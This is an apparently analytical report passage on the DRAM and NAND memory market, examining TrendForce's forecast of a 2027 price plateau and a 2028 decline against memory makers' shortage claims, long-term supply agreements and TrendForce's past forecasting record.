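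TrendForce says that early in the fourth quarter of 2026, companies in the supply chain began to review their production and sales plans for 2027 and 2028. It attributes this to American politics, a possible change in how Nvidia finances neoclouds, and restrictions on advanced chips and rented computing power. These three factors have already slowed DRAM purchases slightly.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 could affect how fast companies build data centers. Candidates of both parties campaigned on electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lawmakers and local officials can slow construction by withholding permits or by making data centers pay more for power lines. A cloud provider doesn't need server memory for a building without electricity, so a six-month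 construction delay can postpone memory orders by about as long.

Elon Musk warned on November 21 that data center delays could force the AI industry to find hundreds of billions of dollars in additional working capital, as 권 reports. A company earns nothing from processors it has paid for but can't yet switch on, so it may have to spend less on its next order.

Neoclouds are more exposed to this than the largest cloud providers because they buy expensive AI processors before they have earned much from renting them out, so they depend on outside money. A supplier such as Nvidia can help by investing in them, guaranteeing their loans or promising to rent capacity they can't fill. If Nvidia offers less of this support, lenders may charge neoclouds more or refuse to lend, and neoclouds will order fewer servers. 第一财经 reports only that Nvidia might adjust its financing policy, so this is a worry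 in the supply chain and not an announced change.

Samsung executive Kim Yong-kwan told an investor conference on November 18 that neoclouds make up only about 8% of the market and that financial trouble at some of them was unlikely to threaten the AI industry's overall growth. Kim may be right about the industry, but 8% is large compared with the 1–2% shortage that TrendForce estimates for 2026. If neoclouds bought 8% of all DRAM and halved their orders, total demand would fall by 4%. Kim probably meant a share of a narrower market, in which case the effect on DRAM would be smaller. Larger cloud providers could also take over a failed neocloud's processors and customers and buy the memory themselves.

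### No probabilities and no upside case

Neither すまほん nor 第一财经 gives a probability for the base case or the bear case. A "base case" is usually the outcome a forecaster considers most likely, but TrendForce could put its chance at 50% or 80%. Neither outlet mentions an upside case, in which prices keep rising in 2028.

An analyst at the brokerage GF Securities in Hong Kong expects the price of conventional DRAM to fall from $16 per gigabyte in 2027 to $8 in 2028, according to 金融界's *广发证券（香港）下调2027年DRAM合约价格涨幅预期* (2026). The analyst's pessimistic case for 2028 is $4 and the optimistic case is $12, which would still be a 25% fall. If the $16 and $8 are yearly averages, prices would have to drop by about 26% in every quarter of 2028, two to three times as fast as the decline TrendForce forecast for early 2025.

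GF Securities revised its forecast because of TrendForce's lower estimate of DRAM demand, so the new forecast is not independent support for TrendForce's view. The broker now expects price increases of 6%, 3%, 0% and 0% in the four quarters of 2027, or 9% in total, close to the bottom of TrendForce's range.

An upside case would be plausible. TrendForce raised its revenue forecasts for 2027 between May and the autumn before cutting them in November. DRAM could stay scarce for another year if cloud providers spend more on servers in 2028 than TrendForce expects, or if new plants open late. Without an upside case, readers may mistake the base case for the best outcome for memory makers, when it is probably closer to the middle of the range.

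### Why shop prices may not follow

Someone who wants more memory for a PC buys a kit, usually two modules, at a retail price rather than the contract price. In late November, a 32 GB DDR5 kit cost about $675 on average in the US, and the price was still rising, according to *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026).

The chips in such a kit cost more than that on the wholesale market. A 32 GB kit contains sixteen 16-gigabit chips.

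| | Price for 32 GB |
|---|---|
| Chips at the September contract price | $768 |
| Chips at the fourth-quarter contract price, if it rises by 10–15% | $845–883 |
| Chips at the spot price of November 27 | $965 |
| Finished kit in US shops, late November | about $675 |

Sellers can't offer kits below the cost of the chips for long. Many are probably still selling modules made from chips that they or their suppliers bought when prices were lower. Module makers such as Apacer had built up large stocks by the summer. Some kits may also contain cheaper chips than the ones DRAMeXchange tracks.

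Once the older stock is gone, retailers will have to pay for modules made from newer chips. If those chips cost the September contract price, and assembly, shipping and the seller's margin add 20% (an invented figure), a kit would cost about $920, over a third more than now. So shop prices could keep rising for months after contract prices go flat. Module makers that have to buy on the spot market will need to charge even more.

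Shoppers can also push retail prices down. In March 2026, TrendForce relayed reports that prices for DDR5 kits were falling while contract prices held firm, and attributed the drop to weak consumer demand. PC Gamer was skeptical. It found that the price of one 32 GB Kingston kit had moved between about $515 and $657 since February, mostly staying at the lower price, so whether it was falling depended on the week. TrendForce's article also quoted a Chinese economist, Bai Wenxi, who thought that the price of 16 GB modules might return to normal by the end of 2026, but it hasn't.

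Spot prices are a better early sign of contract prices than shop prices are, but they can mislead too. In August 2026, FutureSearch wrote that spot prices typically move one to two quarters before contract prices, and pointed to a fall in DDR4 and DDR5 spot prices early in the year. But contract prices kept rising in the second and third quarters.

Phones and laptops follow with a longer delay. A laptop that goes on sale in early 2028 may contain memory that its maker bought in the second half of 2027, at the period's highest prices. Manufacturers can change the specification instead of the price. GeekRadar gives the hypothetical example of a laptop that still costs the same but has a 512 GB drive instead of 1 TB. When DRAM gets cheaper, a manufacturer can do the opposite and put 16 GB into a model that had 8 GB, so buyers may get more memory before they see a lower price.

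## Where memory makers and other analysts disagree

TrendForce expects DRAM prices to stop rising in the second half of 2027, while SK hynix expects memory to be scarce through 2030. TrendForce was forecasting prices, whereas memory makers were mostly describing supply and orders, and they spoke before TrendForce cut its forecasts in November. Morales nevertheless treated the two views as rival predictions, under a headline about a shortage that could end years earlier than memory makers claim.

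### What the makers said in the autumn of 2026

According to *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻, Micron chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said on the company's September 30 earnings call that he expected supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. He could not see when it would catch up with demand. Customers had already committed to buy more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output.

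SK hynix, which reported third-quarter results on October 28, expects the shortage to persist through 2030 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). It also called its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). That claim includes purchases that customers are still negotiating; signed agreements cover more than half of the company's capacity in 2027 and 2028 (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*).

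SK hynix said on the same call that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). Customers may need much less than that, because buyers in a shortage often ask several makers for the same memory. If a customer needs 100 units and three makers can supply 33 each, it might ask each of them for 70 to be safe. Each maker then has requests for more than twice its supply, although total supply is only 1% short of what the customer needs.

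On October 29, Samsung said it expected supply to lag demand through 2027, according to Fortune's *AI's insatiable appetite for chips helps Samsung* (2026). *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (권, 2026) reports that for 2028, Samsung cited the combined views of "various market research firms" without naming them. If TrendForce was one of them, Samsung was relying on a view that TrendForce made more pessimistic four weeks later.

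| | Scarcity | Orders | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, September 30 | 2027 and 2028 tighter than 2026 | more than 75% of 2027 output committed | gross margin to rise until about August 2027 |
| SK hynix, October 28 | shortage through 2030 | more than half of 2027–28 capacity under contract | – |
| Samsung, October 29 | tight supply through 2028 | 2027 HBM sold out | 2027 HBM sold at target prices |

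Micron's margin guidance comes closest to a general price forecast. Its finance chief, Mark Murphy, said that gross margin would be lowest in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and then rise for the rest of that year, which ends around the start of September. Margins rarely rise when prices fall, so the guidance fits TrendForce's forecast that DRAM prices will keep rising until the summer. It fits less well with TrendForce's forecast that NAND flash contract prices will fall from the first quarter of 2027. But NAND brought in only about a quarter of Micron's revenue in the spring of 2026, so higher DRAM prices could make up for the fall.

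### Which disagreements are real

The forecasts for DRAM in 2027 are close. SK hynix expects the DRAM demand that makers can meet to grow by a percentage in the mid-20s, and TrendForce forecast in July that supply would grow by 24%. Micron expects server shipments to grow by a high-teens percentage, while TrendForce expects more than 17%. The forecasts differ more on cloud providers' capital expenditure, which SK hynix expects to grow by more than 60% and TrendForce by 50%. Prices could still level off during a shortage under any of these forecasts.

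The figures for 2026 differ more. Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by a percentage in the mid-20s this year, while the second-hand figure attributed to TrendForce is in the mid-teens. If Micron is right, supply will grow no faster in 2027 than in 2026, when prices rose several-fold. Supply growth would then be a weaker reason to expect prices to level off, and TrendForce's forecast would depend more on demand.

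For NAND flash, Micron and TrendForce disagree about 2027. Micron expects tight supply in both 2027 and 2028, but it said so before Chinese cloud providers cut their SSD orders. SK hynix's forecast is closer to TrendForce's view. SK hynix expects NAND demand to grow by a high-teens percentage in 2027, while TrendForce expects output to grow by 25–30%. Starting from the 4–5% deficit that TrendForce estimated for 2026, demand growth of 18% and supply growth of 27.5% would produce a surplus of about 3%. However, SK hynix may be counting only the demand that chipmakers can supply, in which case it expects output to grow more slowly than TrendForce does.

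The forecasts for DRAM in 2028 are harder to reconcile. TrendForce's base case is that prices of all DRAM products will fall from the first quarter of that year, while Micron expects a tighter market than in 2026, when prices rose steeply. Prices can fall during a slight shortage, but probably not during a shortage worse than the one in 2026.

Samsung expects supply to be tight in 2028, mainly because plants take so long to build that the industry's much higher investment in 2027 will not add many bits by then. It also expects HBM to use more wafer area per bit, because the next generations, HBM4E and HBM5, have larger chips with more layers of metal wiring. Samsung is probably right about the 2027 investment, but much of the new supply in 2028 will come from plants that makers paid for earlier. SK hynix's M15X plant reaches full capacity at the end of 2026, and Micron's ID1 plant should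 produce its first wafers in mid-2027. In June, Mehrotra himself expected industry supply to "improve gradually in 2028", according to the transcript in Platform Aeronaut's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026), though he did not know when it would catch up with demand.

The makers can also help bring about the scarcity they forecast. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, so their forecasts partly reflect their own plans. SK hynix, for example, plans to put up its new buildings early but open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires, which lets it delay output. But any of the three that held back too much would lose sales to the others or to CXMT.

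### The case that long-term agreements weaken the cycle

The memory chip market has gone through repeated booms and busts because buyers and makers react to the same prices at different speeds. In a shortage, buyers order extra and makers start building plants. The plants open years later, when many buyers have full warehouses and have stopped ordering. Makers still have to pay for the plants, so they keep producing and accept lower prices.

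The makers argue that multi-year agreements change this. Customers who must pay for what they order have less reason to exaggerate their needs, and makers can build plants to meet purchases customers have already promised. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, describes a shift from boom and bust toward a business limited by contracts and supply, but adds "for now".

A year earlier, the makers did not want such agreements. In late November 2025, Samsung was reluctant to promise large volumes to particular customers while prices were rising, and SK hynix preferred short contracts because it expected several years of increases, according to the Korean newspaper Hankyung, cited in TrendForce's *Memory Price Rally May Run Past 2028* (2025). A seller that accepts a maximum price in return for a minimum is protecting itself against a fall, so the makers may consider a fall more likely than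 they did in 2025. Another possible explanation is that customers offered better terms, including large deposits that nobody was paying before.

The agreements could also make a later surplus larger. TrendForce said in June that contracts with minimum and maximum prices could encourage makers to expand faster between 2027 and 2030. Micron plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second, and Murphy said long-term agreements gave it a clear enough view of demand to build. If all three makers build for the same promised demand and customers then buy only the minimum, the makers will have to find other buyers for the extra chips.

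### How much of the supply is under contract

*Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, October 19, 2026) reports that the agreements usually last three to five years. The 70% in the title is an upper limit, and the makers' own figures are mostly lower or refer to later years.

| | Share covered | Measured in | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | more than 50% | production capacity | 2027 and 2028 |
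| Samsung | 60–70% (target) | production capacity | 2030 |
| Micron, 26 agreements | more than 35% | revenue | until 2030 |
| Micron, first 16 agreements | about 20% of DRAM, a third of NAND | volume | until 2030 |

Samsung had signed long-term contracts with 10 large customers by late October and was negotiating with 10 more, including phone, car and network companies, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*. SK hynix has signed 14 customers and intends to keep the share under long-term contracts at about half, so that it can adjust the rest to the market. Micron's share under such contracts is 35%, much lower than the 75% of its 2027 output that customers have committed to buy. The difference is presumably shorter commitments, such as yearly HBM contracts.

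The spread of agreements may also explain trade reports in October, relayed by Han, that DRAM supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. Customers without agreements could lose that much of their supply even while total output grows.

Suppose memory makers produce 100 units and have promised 30 of them under long-term agreements, which leaves 70 for everyone else. Output then grows by 24%, to 124. If agreements now cover 60% of it, everyone else gets 50 units, 29% less than before. If agreements cover 70%, everyone else gets 37, or 47% less. The starting figure of 30 is invented, but the example shows how buyers without agreements can report a severe cut in supply in a year of record output.

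### Volume, price and deposits

Micron's agreements have three main terms:

- Volume: The customer must pay for a minimum quantity even if it doesn't take delivery. Lawyers call this "take-or-pay".
- Price: Most of the agreements have a minimum and a maximum price. The price is reset every quarter within that range, according to Futurum's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* (2026). About a quarter of the revenue under agreements has no set price terms, and the two sides regularly negotiate a price based on the market.
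- Deposit: The customer pays cash or provides a bank guarantee at the start. Micron doesn't count the cash as payment for memory and returns it, mostly in the second half of the term.

SK hynix's terms are similar. 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*, reports that the company's agreements normally run for five years, with a price that follows the market within an agreed range and a deposit to make sure customers carry out their plans.

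How TrendForce's forecast affects these customers depends on the price range in their agreements. Micron said in June that its largest agreements generally cap the price of existing products at the market price in the second quarter of 2026. Server DDR5 then cost 77% of its price in the fourth quarter of 2026, so a customer with such an agreement now pays about 23% less than the market price. On the middle path of TrendForce's forecast, that customer would pay 35% less than the market price at the end of 2027.

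When market prices fall, this customer's price stays the same until the market drops below the maximum. In the milder of the two invented examples for 2028, the index ends the year at 97, so the customer would still pay 77. In the steeper example, it ends at 72, and the customer's price would fall by about 6%. A drop in TrendForce's contract prices could therefore leave some of the largest buyers' bills unchanged. Micron has since negotiated any new prices at higher levels, so customers that signed later would see their prices fall sooner.

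### Whether the contracts would hold in a downturn

Customers have the most reason to break an agreement when the market price is below their minimum price. Micron hasn't disclosed its minimum prices, but its June figures allow a rough estimate. The first 16 agreements cover about 20% of its DRAM volume and a third of its NAND volume. Those shares of its sales in the quarter it had just reported would have been worth about $9.6 billion. At that rate, they would bring in $172 billion over the 18 quarters to the end of 2030. Micron put the minimum revenue from 14 of the agreements at about $100 billion, or 58% of that total.

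The average minimum price could therefore be somewhat over half the spring 2026 price. It would be lower if the promised volumes grow each year, and higher if the two agreements left out of the $100 billion are large. The estimate fits Micron's statement that the minimum prices allow margins well above the peak of any past cycle. Micron's costs were about 15% of revenue that quarter, so at 58% of the spring price its gross margin would still be about 74%.

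DRAM prices would have to fall by more than 60% from TrendForce's middle forecast for late 2027 to reach such a minimum. If they fell by less, customers would pay the market price or less and would gain little by breaking their agreements. The minimum prices also give Micron little protection, because its price on these agreements could fall by about 40% even if every customer kept its contract.

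A customer might also want to leave its contract because it needs less memory. S&P Global (2026) describes the $100 billion as the minimum revenue that Micron can legally enforce. A customer that leaves loses its deposit, according to Fortune (2026). By September, deposits and guarantees had grown to $32 billion, about 21% of the roughly $150 billion in minimum obligations.

The deposit matters more as the term goes on. For example, a five-year agreement that began in 2026 might require minimum purchases of $20 million a year and a deposit of $21 million. At the start of 2028, the customer still has to buy $60 million of memory. If Micron still holds the whole deposit, quitting costs the customer 35% of the remaining purchases, so quitting saves money only if the market price is more than 35% below the minimum price. Micron could also sue for the rest.

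In practice, the two sides may renegotiate. Micron wants to keep a cloud provider that buys billions of dollars of memory every year, and the provider could ask for lower volumes now in return for a longer contract. Sellers have bargaining power too, and in late 2025 SK hynix reportedly stopped shipments and reopened negotiations, which raised its prices by about 40%. Those were ordinary short-term deals without the guarantees of the new agreements, but they suggest that a large change in market prices can lead a buyer or seller to reopen an agreed price.

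Agreements don't eliminate a surplus, even when customers honor them. A customer that has to take memory it doesn't need can store it, resell it or cancel its purchases outside the agreement, as some Chinese cloud providers did with DRAM. Each of these lowers demand for memory sold without a contract.

The new agreements have not yet been tested by a fall in DRAM contract prices. The first test will probably come in NAND flash, since TrendForce expects NAND contract prices to fall about a year before those of DRAM.

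### Forecasts by other analysts

Counterpoint Research expects the market to stabilize around mid-2027, close to TrendForce's plateau. Sigmaintell, the Beijing consultancy that expects a narrower supply gap in 2027, forecasts growth through 2028 and a possible pullback in 2029 as AI applications change, according to Chiang. This could be consistent with TrendForce's downturn a year earlier, because a market's revenue can grow while prices fall. If the average price in 2028 is 8% lower and makers sell 25% more bits, revenue rises by 15%.

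TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* says prices are unlikely to fall meaningfully until capacity catches up, which it expects to take years. It argues that high prices no longer reduce demand much, because device makers already install the minimum memory that users accept and AI servers perform worse with less. The point about AI servers is weaker than it looks, because cloud providers reduced the memory in their servers in the first half of 2026, and Micron told investors that slower growth in memory per server was allowing more servers to ship.

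DRAM makers could meet TechInsights' earlier profit forecast even if prices fell sharply in 2028. In its second-quarter update, TechInsights expected Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to earn about $1.7 trillion in DRAM operating income from 2026 to 2028. If the three companies receive 90% of the DRAM revenue TrendForce forecasts for 2026 and 2027, and keep three-quarters of it as operating income, they would earn about $1.24 trillion in those two years. That would leave $460 billion for 2028, about 40% less than in 2027. However, TechInsights probably assumed lower prices for all three years and wasn't predicting a collapse.

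The longest forecast comes from Chen Li-bai, chairman of the Taiwanese memory-module maker Adata, who said in July that the shortage could last another decade despite new factories (Udinmwen, 2026, *Adata boss says DRAM shortage to last another decade*). TechInsights estimates that a new plant takes three to five years from groundbreaking to meaningful output. For the shortage to last ten years, demand would therefore have to outgrow at least two rounds of new plants, even though companies would know about the shortage when planning them.

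| | Date | Forecast | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adata's chairman | July 2026 | shortage for about ten more years | supply |
| Sigmaintell | September 2026 | narrower gap in 2027, possible pullback in 2029 | supply gap and market growth |
| TrendForce | November 2026 | possible plateau in late 2027, fall in 2028 | DRAM contract prices |
| Counterpoint | – | stabilization around mid-2027 | the market |
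| TechInsights | – | high for years | DRAM and NAND prices |

### What each party has to gain

Memory makers benefit when others expect a long shortage. Customers who fear shortages until 2030 are more willing to sign five-year agreements and pay deposits, and investors pay more for the makers' shares. SK hynix's shares rose almost 11% on the day of its call. Samsung's fell a day later, despite record profits and a forecast of a worsening shortage, because investors doubted that the technology boom would last, according to The Irish Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening* (2026). Adata sells modules and drives made from chips it has bought, so it gains if prices rise between purchase and sale.

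TechInsights ends its article on high prices with an advertisement for its own research. TrendForce also sells research to both makers and buyers, so it has no obvious reason to prefer high or low forecasts. But it benefits from attention and from changing forecasts, which give clients a reason to keep subscribing. Its news service, which works independently of its research team, also reports other people's predictions. That service published the December 2025 headline about a rally lasting past 2028 and based it on a Hankyung report, so the headline wasn't a TrendForce forecast that the firm later reversed.

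These interests are a reason to check the forecasts, but they can't show which ones are wrong. Makers want investors to expect strong demand whether or not a downturn is coming. They also know their order books and construction schedules better than any outside analyst. TrendForce speaks to both makers and their customers, but customers may not tell it about cuts until they have decided on them.

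Buyers' behavior is useful evidence because they would gain from lower prices. Micron's customers have provided $32 billion in deposits and guarantees, and some have signed agreements that run to 2031. They evidently expect to need the memory and worry about not getting it. This is stronger evidence for the makers' view that memory is scarce than against TrendForce's price forecast, because a customer whose maximum price was set in spring 2026 can come out ahead even if DRAM gets cheaper in 2028.

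## How TrendForce's earlier memory forecasts turned out

TrendForce's first forecasts of memory revenue for 2026 and 2027 were far too low. It raised them at least twice before cutting them in November 2026.

| Date of forecast | Revenue in 2026 | Revenue in 2027 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 22, 2026 | $552 billion | $843 billion | 53% |
| May 29, 2026 | $889 billion | $1,283 billion | 44% |
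| November 25, 2026 | $1,007 billion (implied) | $1,572 billion | 56% |

The January totals are from DRAMeXchange, and the May totals are from TrendForce's release on AI agents. TrendForce also sells a report dated October 1 that covers revenue in both years, but the free listing gives only the title.

In November, TrendForce lowered its 2027 forecast from the previous one, which was probably in the October report, but the new forecast was still 87% above January's. If the cut was about $90 billion, as a rough estimate from TrendForce's price forecasts suggests, the previous forecast was about $1.66 trillion, nearly twice January's.

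TrendForce raised its estimate of the 2026 market by 83% between January and November. Its 2027 forecast also rose, so the growth TrendForce expected in 2027 hardly changed. The January estimate for 2026 was therefore much too low, while the growth forecast for 2027 is still untested.

Other forecasts were also too low. In April, the American research firm Gartner (2026) expected memory revenue of $633 billion in 2026 and $748 billion in 2027. In August, Gartner (2026) raised these figures to $837 billion and $1,076 billion. Its August figure for 2026 was still 6% below the one TrendForce had published in May.

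### What TrendForce missed

In November 2025, TrendForce expected memory makers to invest cautiously in 2026, output to grow little, and NAND flash to be scarce all year. It also got the direction of prices right. The table of contents of its *2026 Memory Price Forecast* (2025), from early October, already mentions a "structural price increase". Its large errors were about demand and how much buyers would pay.

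| For 2026 | Forecast between October 2025 and January 2026 | Figure from July to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending on NAND flash | $22.2 billion | $23.6 billion |
| Server shipments | +4% | +17% |
| Smartphone production | -2% | -15% to -20% |
| DRAM revenue | $404 billion | $682 billion |
| NAND flash revenue | $147 billion | $325 billion |

TrendForce's estimate of what NAND makers would spend on production was only 6% too low, but NAND revenue was more than twice its forecast.

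TrendForce published the 4% forecast for servers in October 2025. It expected cloud providers to put more memory in each server, but not to buy so many more servers. By July 2026, it had raised the figure to 17%. Its forecasts of cloud providers' capital expenditure also rose. In May, it expected the nine largest providers to spend 79% more in 2026 than in 2025. In August, it expected major providers, possibly a slightly different group, to spend 98% more.

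The smartphone forecast was wrong in the other direction, partly because memory became so expensive. DRAMeXchange had warned in November 2025 that phone production could fall further if memory became scarcer or retail prices rose more than expected. TrendForce later estimated a 15–20% fall, according to Circuits Assembly's *NAND Flash Shortages to Ease in Second Half of 2027*.

TrendForce did better on the relative price of different kinds of DRAM. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3e, then the newest HBM, cost more than four times as much as DDR5. TrendForce predicted in October 2025 that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3e from the first quarter of 2026, and its later estimates match that prediction. TechInsights' independent findings also support it, because HBM was selling for nearly the same price as conventional DRAM although it costs roughly three times as much to make.

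### Errors about price and errors about volume

TrendForce's January forecast for 2026 DRAM revenue was too low mostly because TrendForce underestimated prices. Revenue for 2026 is now 69% above that forecast. If TrendForce had expected makers to sell 10% more bits and they sold 25% more, roughly what Micron estimates, the extra bits would raise revenue by 14% (1.25 / 1.10), and prices would have to be 48% higher than expected to explain the rest. If makers sold only as many bits as TrendForce expected, higher prices would explain the whole error.

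However, a small error about demand can cause a large error about price when makers can't produce more. Suppose a 1% price increase reduces orders by 0.3%. If demand is 10% higher than expected and supply is fixed, the price has to be 37% higher to bring orders back in line with supply. A 17% error in demand would explain the whole 69%.

By the same arithmetic, if demand is 10% lower than expected, the price has to be about 30% lower for makers to sell the same output. A forecaster could therefore be nearly right about server shipments in 2028 but far off about how much DRAM prices fall.

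### How the error grew during 2026

TrendForce's January release gives DRAM revenue only for the whole year, but other figures allow a rough quarterly estimate. Revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 was about $55 billion, based on Counterpoint's figure for the third quarter and the 29.4% growth that TrendForce later reported. In January, TrendForce expected prices to rise by over 60% in the first quarter, which would bring revenue to $88 billion if shipments stayed flat. To reach $404 billion for the year, revenue would then have to grow by only about 9% in each remaining quarter.

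The actual figures for the second and third quarters are based on *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026), which reported on December 1 that TrendForce put third-quarter revenue at $192.6 billion, up 24.5% from the second quarter. The fourth-quarter figure assumes that prices rise by 17.5%, the middle of TrendForce's current range for all DRAM, and that shipments stay flat. The first-quarter figure is the $682 billion for the year minus the other three quarters.

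| DRAM revenue in 2026 | January forecast (reconstructed) | Later figures | Later figure divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $88 billion | $108 billion | 1.2 |
| Second quarter | $96 billion | $155 billion | 1.6 |
| Third quarter | $105 billion | $193 billion | 1.8 |
| Fourth quarter | $115 billion | $226 billion | 2.0 |

The forecast was moderately too low for the quarter that had just begun, and by the end of the year revenue was about twice what the forecast had implied.

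This is to be expected, since TrendForce talks to buyers and makers while they negotiate the next quarter's prices, and makers can't change their output much within a quarter. To forecast a year or more ahead, TrendForce also has to predict cloud providers' budgets, when new plants will open and how customers will react to unprecedented prices.

Errors also carry over from one quarter to the next. If each quarter's forecast is 5% too low and the errors compound, the price is 22% above the original forecast after four quarters and 48% above it after eight, the time from the fourth quarter of 2026 to the fourth quarter of 2028. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the typical error is about 10% after four quarters and 14% after eight.

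### Quarterly contract price forecasts

TrendForce's record is mixed even for single quarters.

| | First forecast | Later forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional DRAM, Q4 2025 | +8–13% | +18–23% (October 29) | +45–50% |
| DRAM, Q1 2026 | over +60% (January 22) | – | revenue roughly doubled |
| DRAM, Q3 2026 | +13–18% (early July) | – | revenue +24.5% |
| Conventional DRAM, Q4 2026 | +10–15% (early October) | +10–15% (December 1) | not yet known |
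| NAND flash, Q4 2026 | +15–20% (early October) | +8–13% (November) | not yet known |

The forecast for the fourth quarter of 2025 was the clearest failure. On October 29, with two months of the quarter left, TrendForce roughly doubled its forecast and said it would probably have to raise it again. Prices still ended the quarter about 22% higher than the middle of the new range implied. One reason may be that prices had never risen so fast. According to TrendForce's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak* (2026), the largest quarterly increases had historically been around 35%. The same release puts the fourth-quarter increase at 53–58%, not 45–50%, perhaps because it covers a different mix of products.

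For the first and third quarters of 2026, revenue is an indirect check on the price forecasts. The doubling of revenue in the first quarter is approximate because it comes from the reconstruction above. It suggests that prices rose by more than 60%, though TrendForce had also said that prices in some categories might nearly double.

TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026) gives TrendForce's forecast that memory prices would rise more slowly in the third quarter. Within a week, supply-chain sources described faster increases than expected, according to Han's *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices* (2026). If shipments grew by 4%, the revenue figure implies that the average price rose by about 20%, slightly above the top of TrendForce's range.

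TrendForce did much better that quarter than the investment firm Susquehanna. In September, with most of the quarter over, Susquehanna expected average DRAM prices to rise by 50%, as 정 reported. Revenue grew by only 24.5%, so prices could have risen that much only if shipments had fallen by 17%.

Revenue is an imperfect substitute for contract prices because it includes HBM and sales at older prices. In the fourth quarter of 2025, contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 45–50%, but DRAM revenue rose by only 29.4%. The contract price increase in the third quarter of 2026 may therefore have been larger than 20%. 박 also reports that TrendForce expects a smaller price increase in the fourth quarter than in the third. Since TrendForce forecasts 15–20% for all DRAM in the fourth quarter, the third-quarter increase was probably near or above the top of the July range.

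A single range also doesn't show how much makers differ. In the third quarter, DRAM revenue rose by 43% at SK hynix, 19% at Samsung and 10% at Micron. Some of this comes from differences in shipments and in the dates of Micron's financial quarters, but average selling price also rose most at SK hynix. A buyer could have paid much more or much less than TrendForce's range suggested, even if the forecast was right on average.

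### TrendForce measures its own results

TrendForce supplies both the contract price forecasts and the prices used to check them. If the buyers and makers it talks to are unrepresentative, the same bias can affect both, and the forecast will look more accurate than it was. Contract prices may also move toward the forecast if negotiators start from TrendForce's range.

TrendForce shows little sign of adjusting the outcomes it reports to match its forecasts. For one quarter, it predicted an increase of 18–23% and later reported an increase of 45–50%.

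Revenue is easier to check because makers report their sales to investors. TrendForce's figure of $192.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026 is within about 4% of Counterpoint's estimate of just under $200 billion. 이데일리's *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 점유율 38%로 1위* (2026) also reports that the DRAM market had grown almost fivefold in a year.

But TrendForce's revenue estimates also change. In January 2026, TrendForce put 2025 DRAM revenue at $165.7 billion. The growth rate in its May release implies about $153.5 billion, 7% less. The January figure was presumably still partly an estimate, since few makers had published full fourth-quarter results. A change in the starting figure can therefore account for some of the difference between a forecast and an outcome.

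### Its record before a fall in prices

The forecasts from late 2025 and 2026 mostly show how well TrendForce predicts DRAM prices when they are rising, so they provide too little evidence to judge its forecast of a fall in 2028. Its forecast of the price fall in the first quarter of 2025 adds little, because TrendForce published it on December 30, 2024, two days before the quarter began.

The DRAM downturns of 2018–2019 and 2022–2023 would be better tests. A fair comparison would take the releases TrendForce published two to six quarters before contract prices started to fall and check whether they predicted the fall, its timing and its steepness. Including releases from after the fall began would make the record look too good. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether TrendForce can predict a DRAM downturn a year ahead.

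TrendForce attributes the 2017–2019 memory boom largely to the expansion of cloud data centers and considers the current boom different, according to TelecomLead's *AI Boom to Drive Memory Market to $551.6 bn by 2026*. But data centers are also the main buyers this time, and the earlier boom ended in a downturn, so this one could too, despite strong demand from cloud providers.

More recently, TrendForce has changed its forecast for NAND flash. In January 2026, it expected contract prices for both DRAM and NAND to rise through 2027. In late July, it expected downward pressure on NAND prices in the second half of 2027, and by November it expected them to start falling in the first quarter of 2027. If prices do fall then, the January forecast will have been wrong about their direction in 2027, the July forecast will have been about two quarters too late, and TrendForce will have predicted the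 correct quarter only a month or two before it began.

There is no such series to compare for DRAM. In May, TrendForce expected upward pressure on DRAM prices to last through 2027, which is compatible with a fall in 2028. In its November scenarios, TrendForce moved the end of the increases somewhat earlier and added an outlook for the following year.

TrendForce may also adjust its forecasts too slowly. If a forecaster uses all the available information, its next revision should be about as likely to go up as down. In this boom, TrendForce's revisions have often continued in the same direction. Its forecast for phone production in 2026 went from growth of 0.1% to a fall of 2%, and then to a fall of 15–20%. Its forecast for the increase in DRAM prices in the fourth quarter of 2025 rose from 8–13% to 18–23%, and prices ended up rising even more. Its forecast for total revenue in 2026 rose from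 $552 billion to $889 billion, and then to about $1,007 billion.

If TrendForce reacts as slowly to bad news as it did to good news, its first forecasts of a fall in DRAM prices will be too mild, and it will cut its revenue forecast again after November's cut. But the earlier revisions all come from one boom, and unexpectedly strong demand for servers caused most of them, so they are closer to a single observation than to several independent ones.
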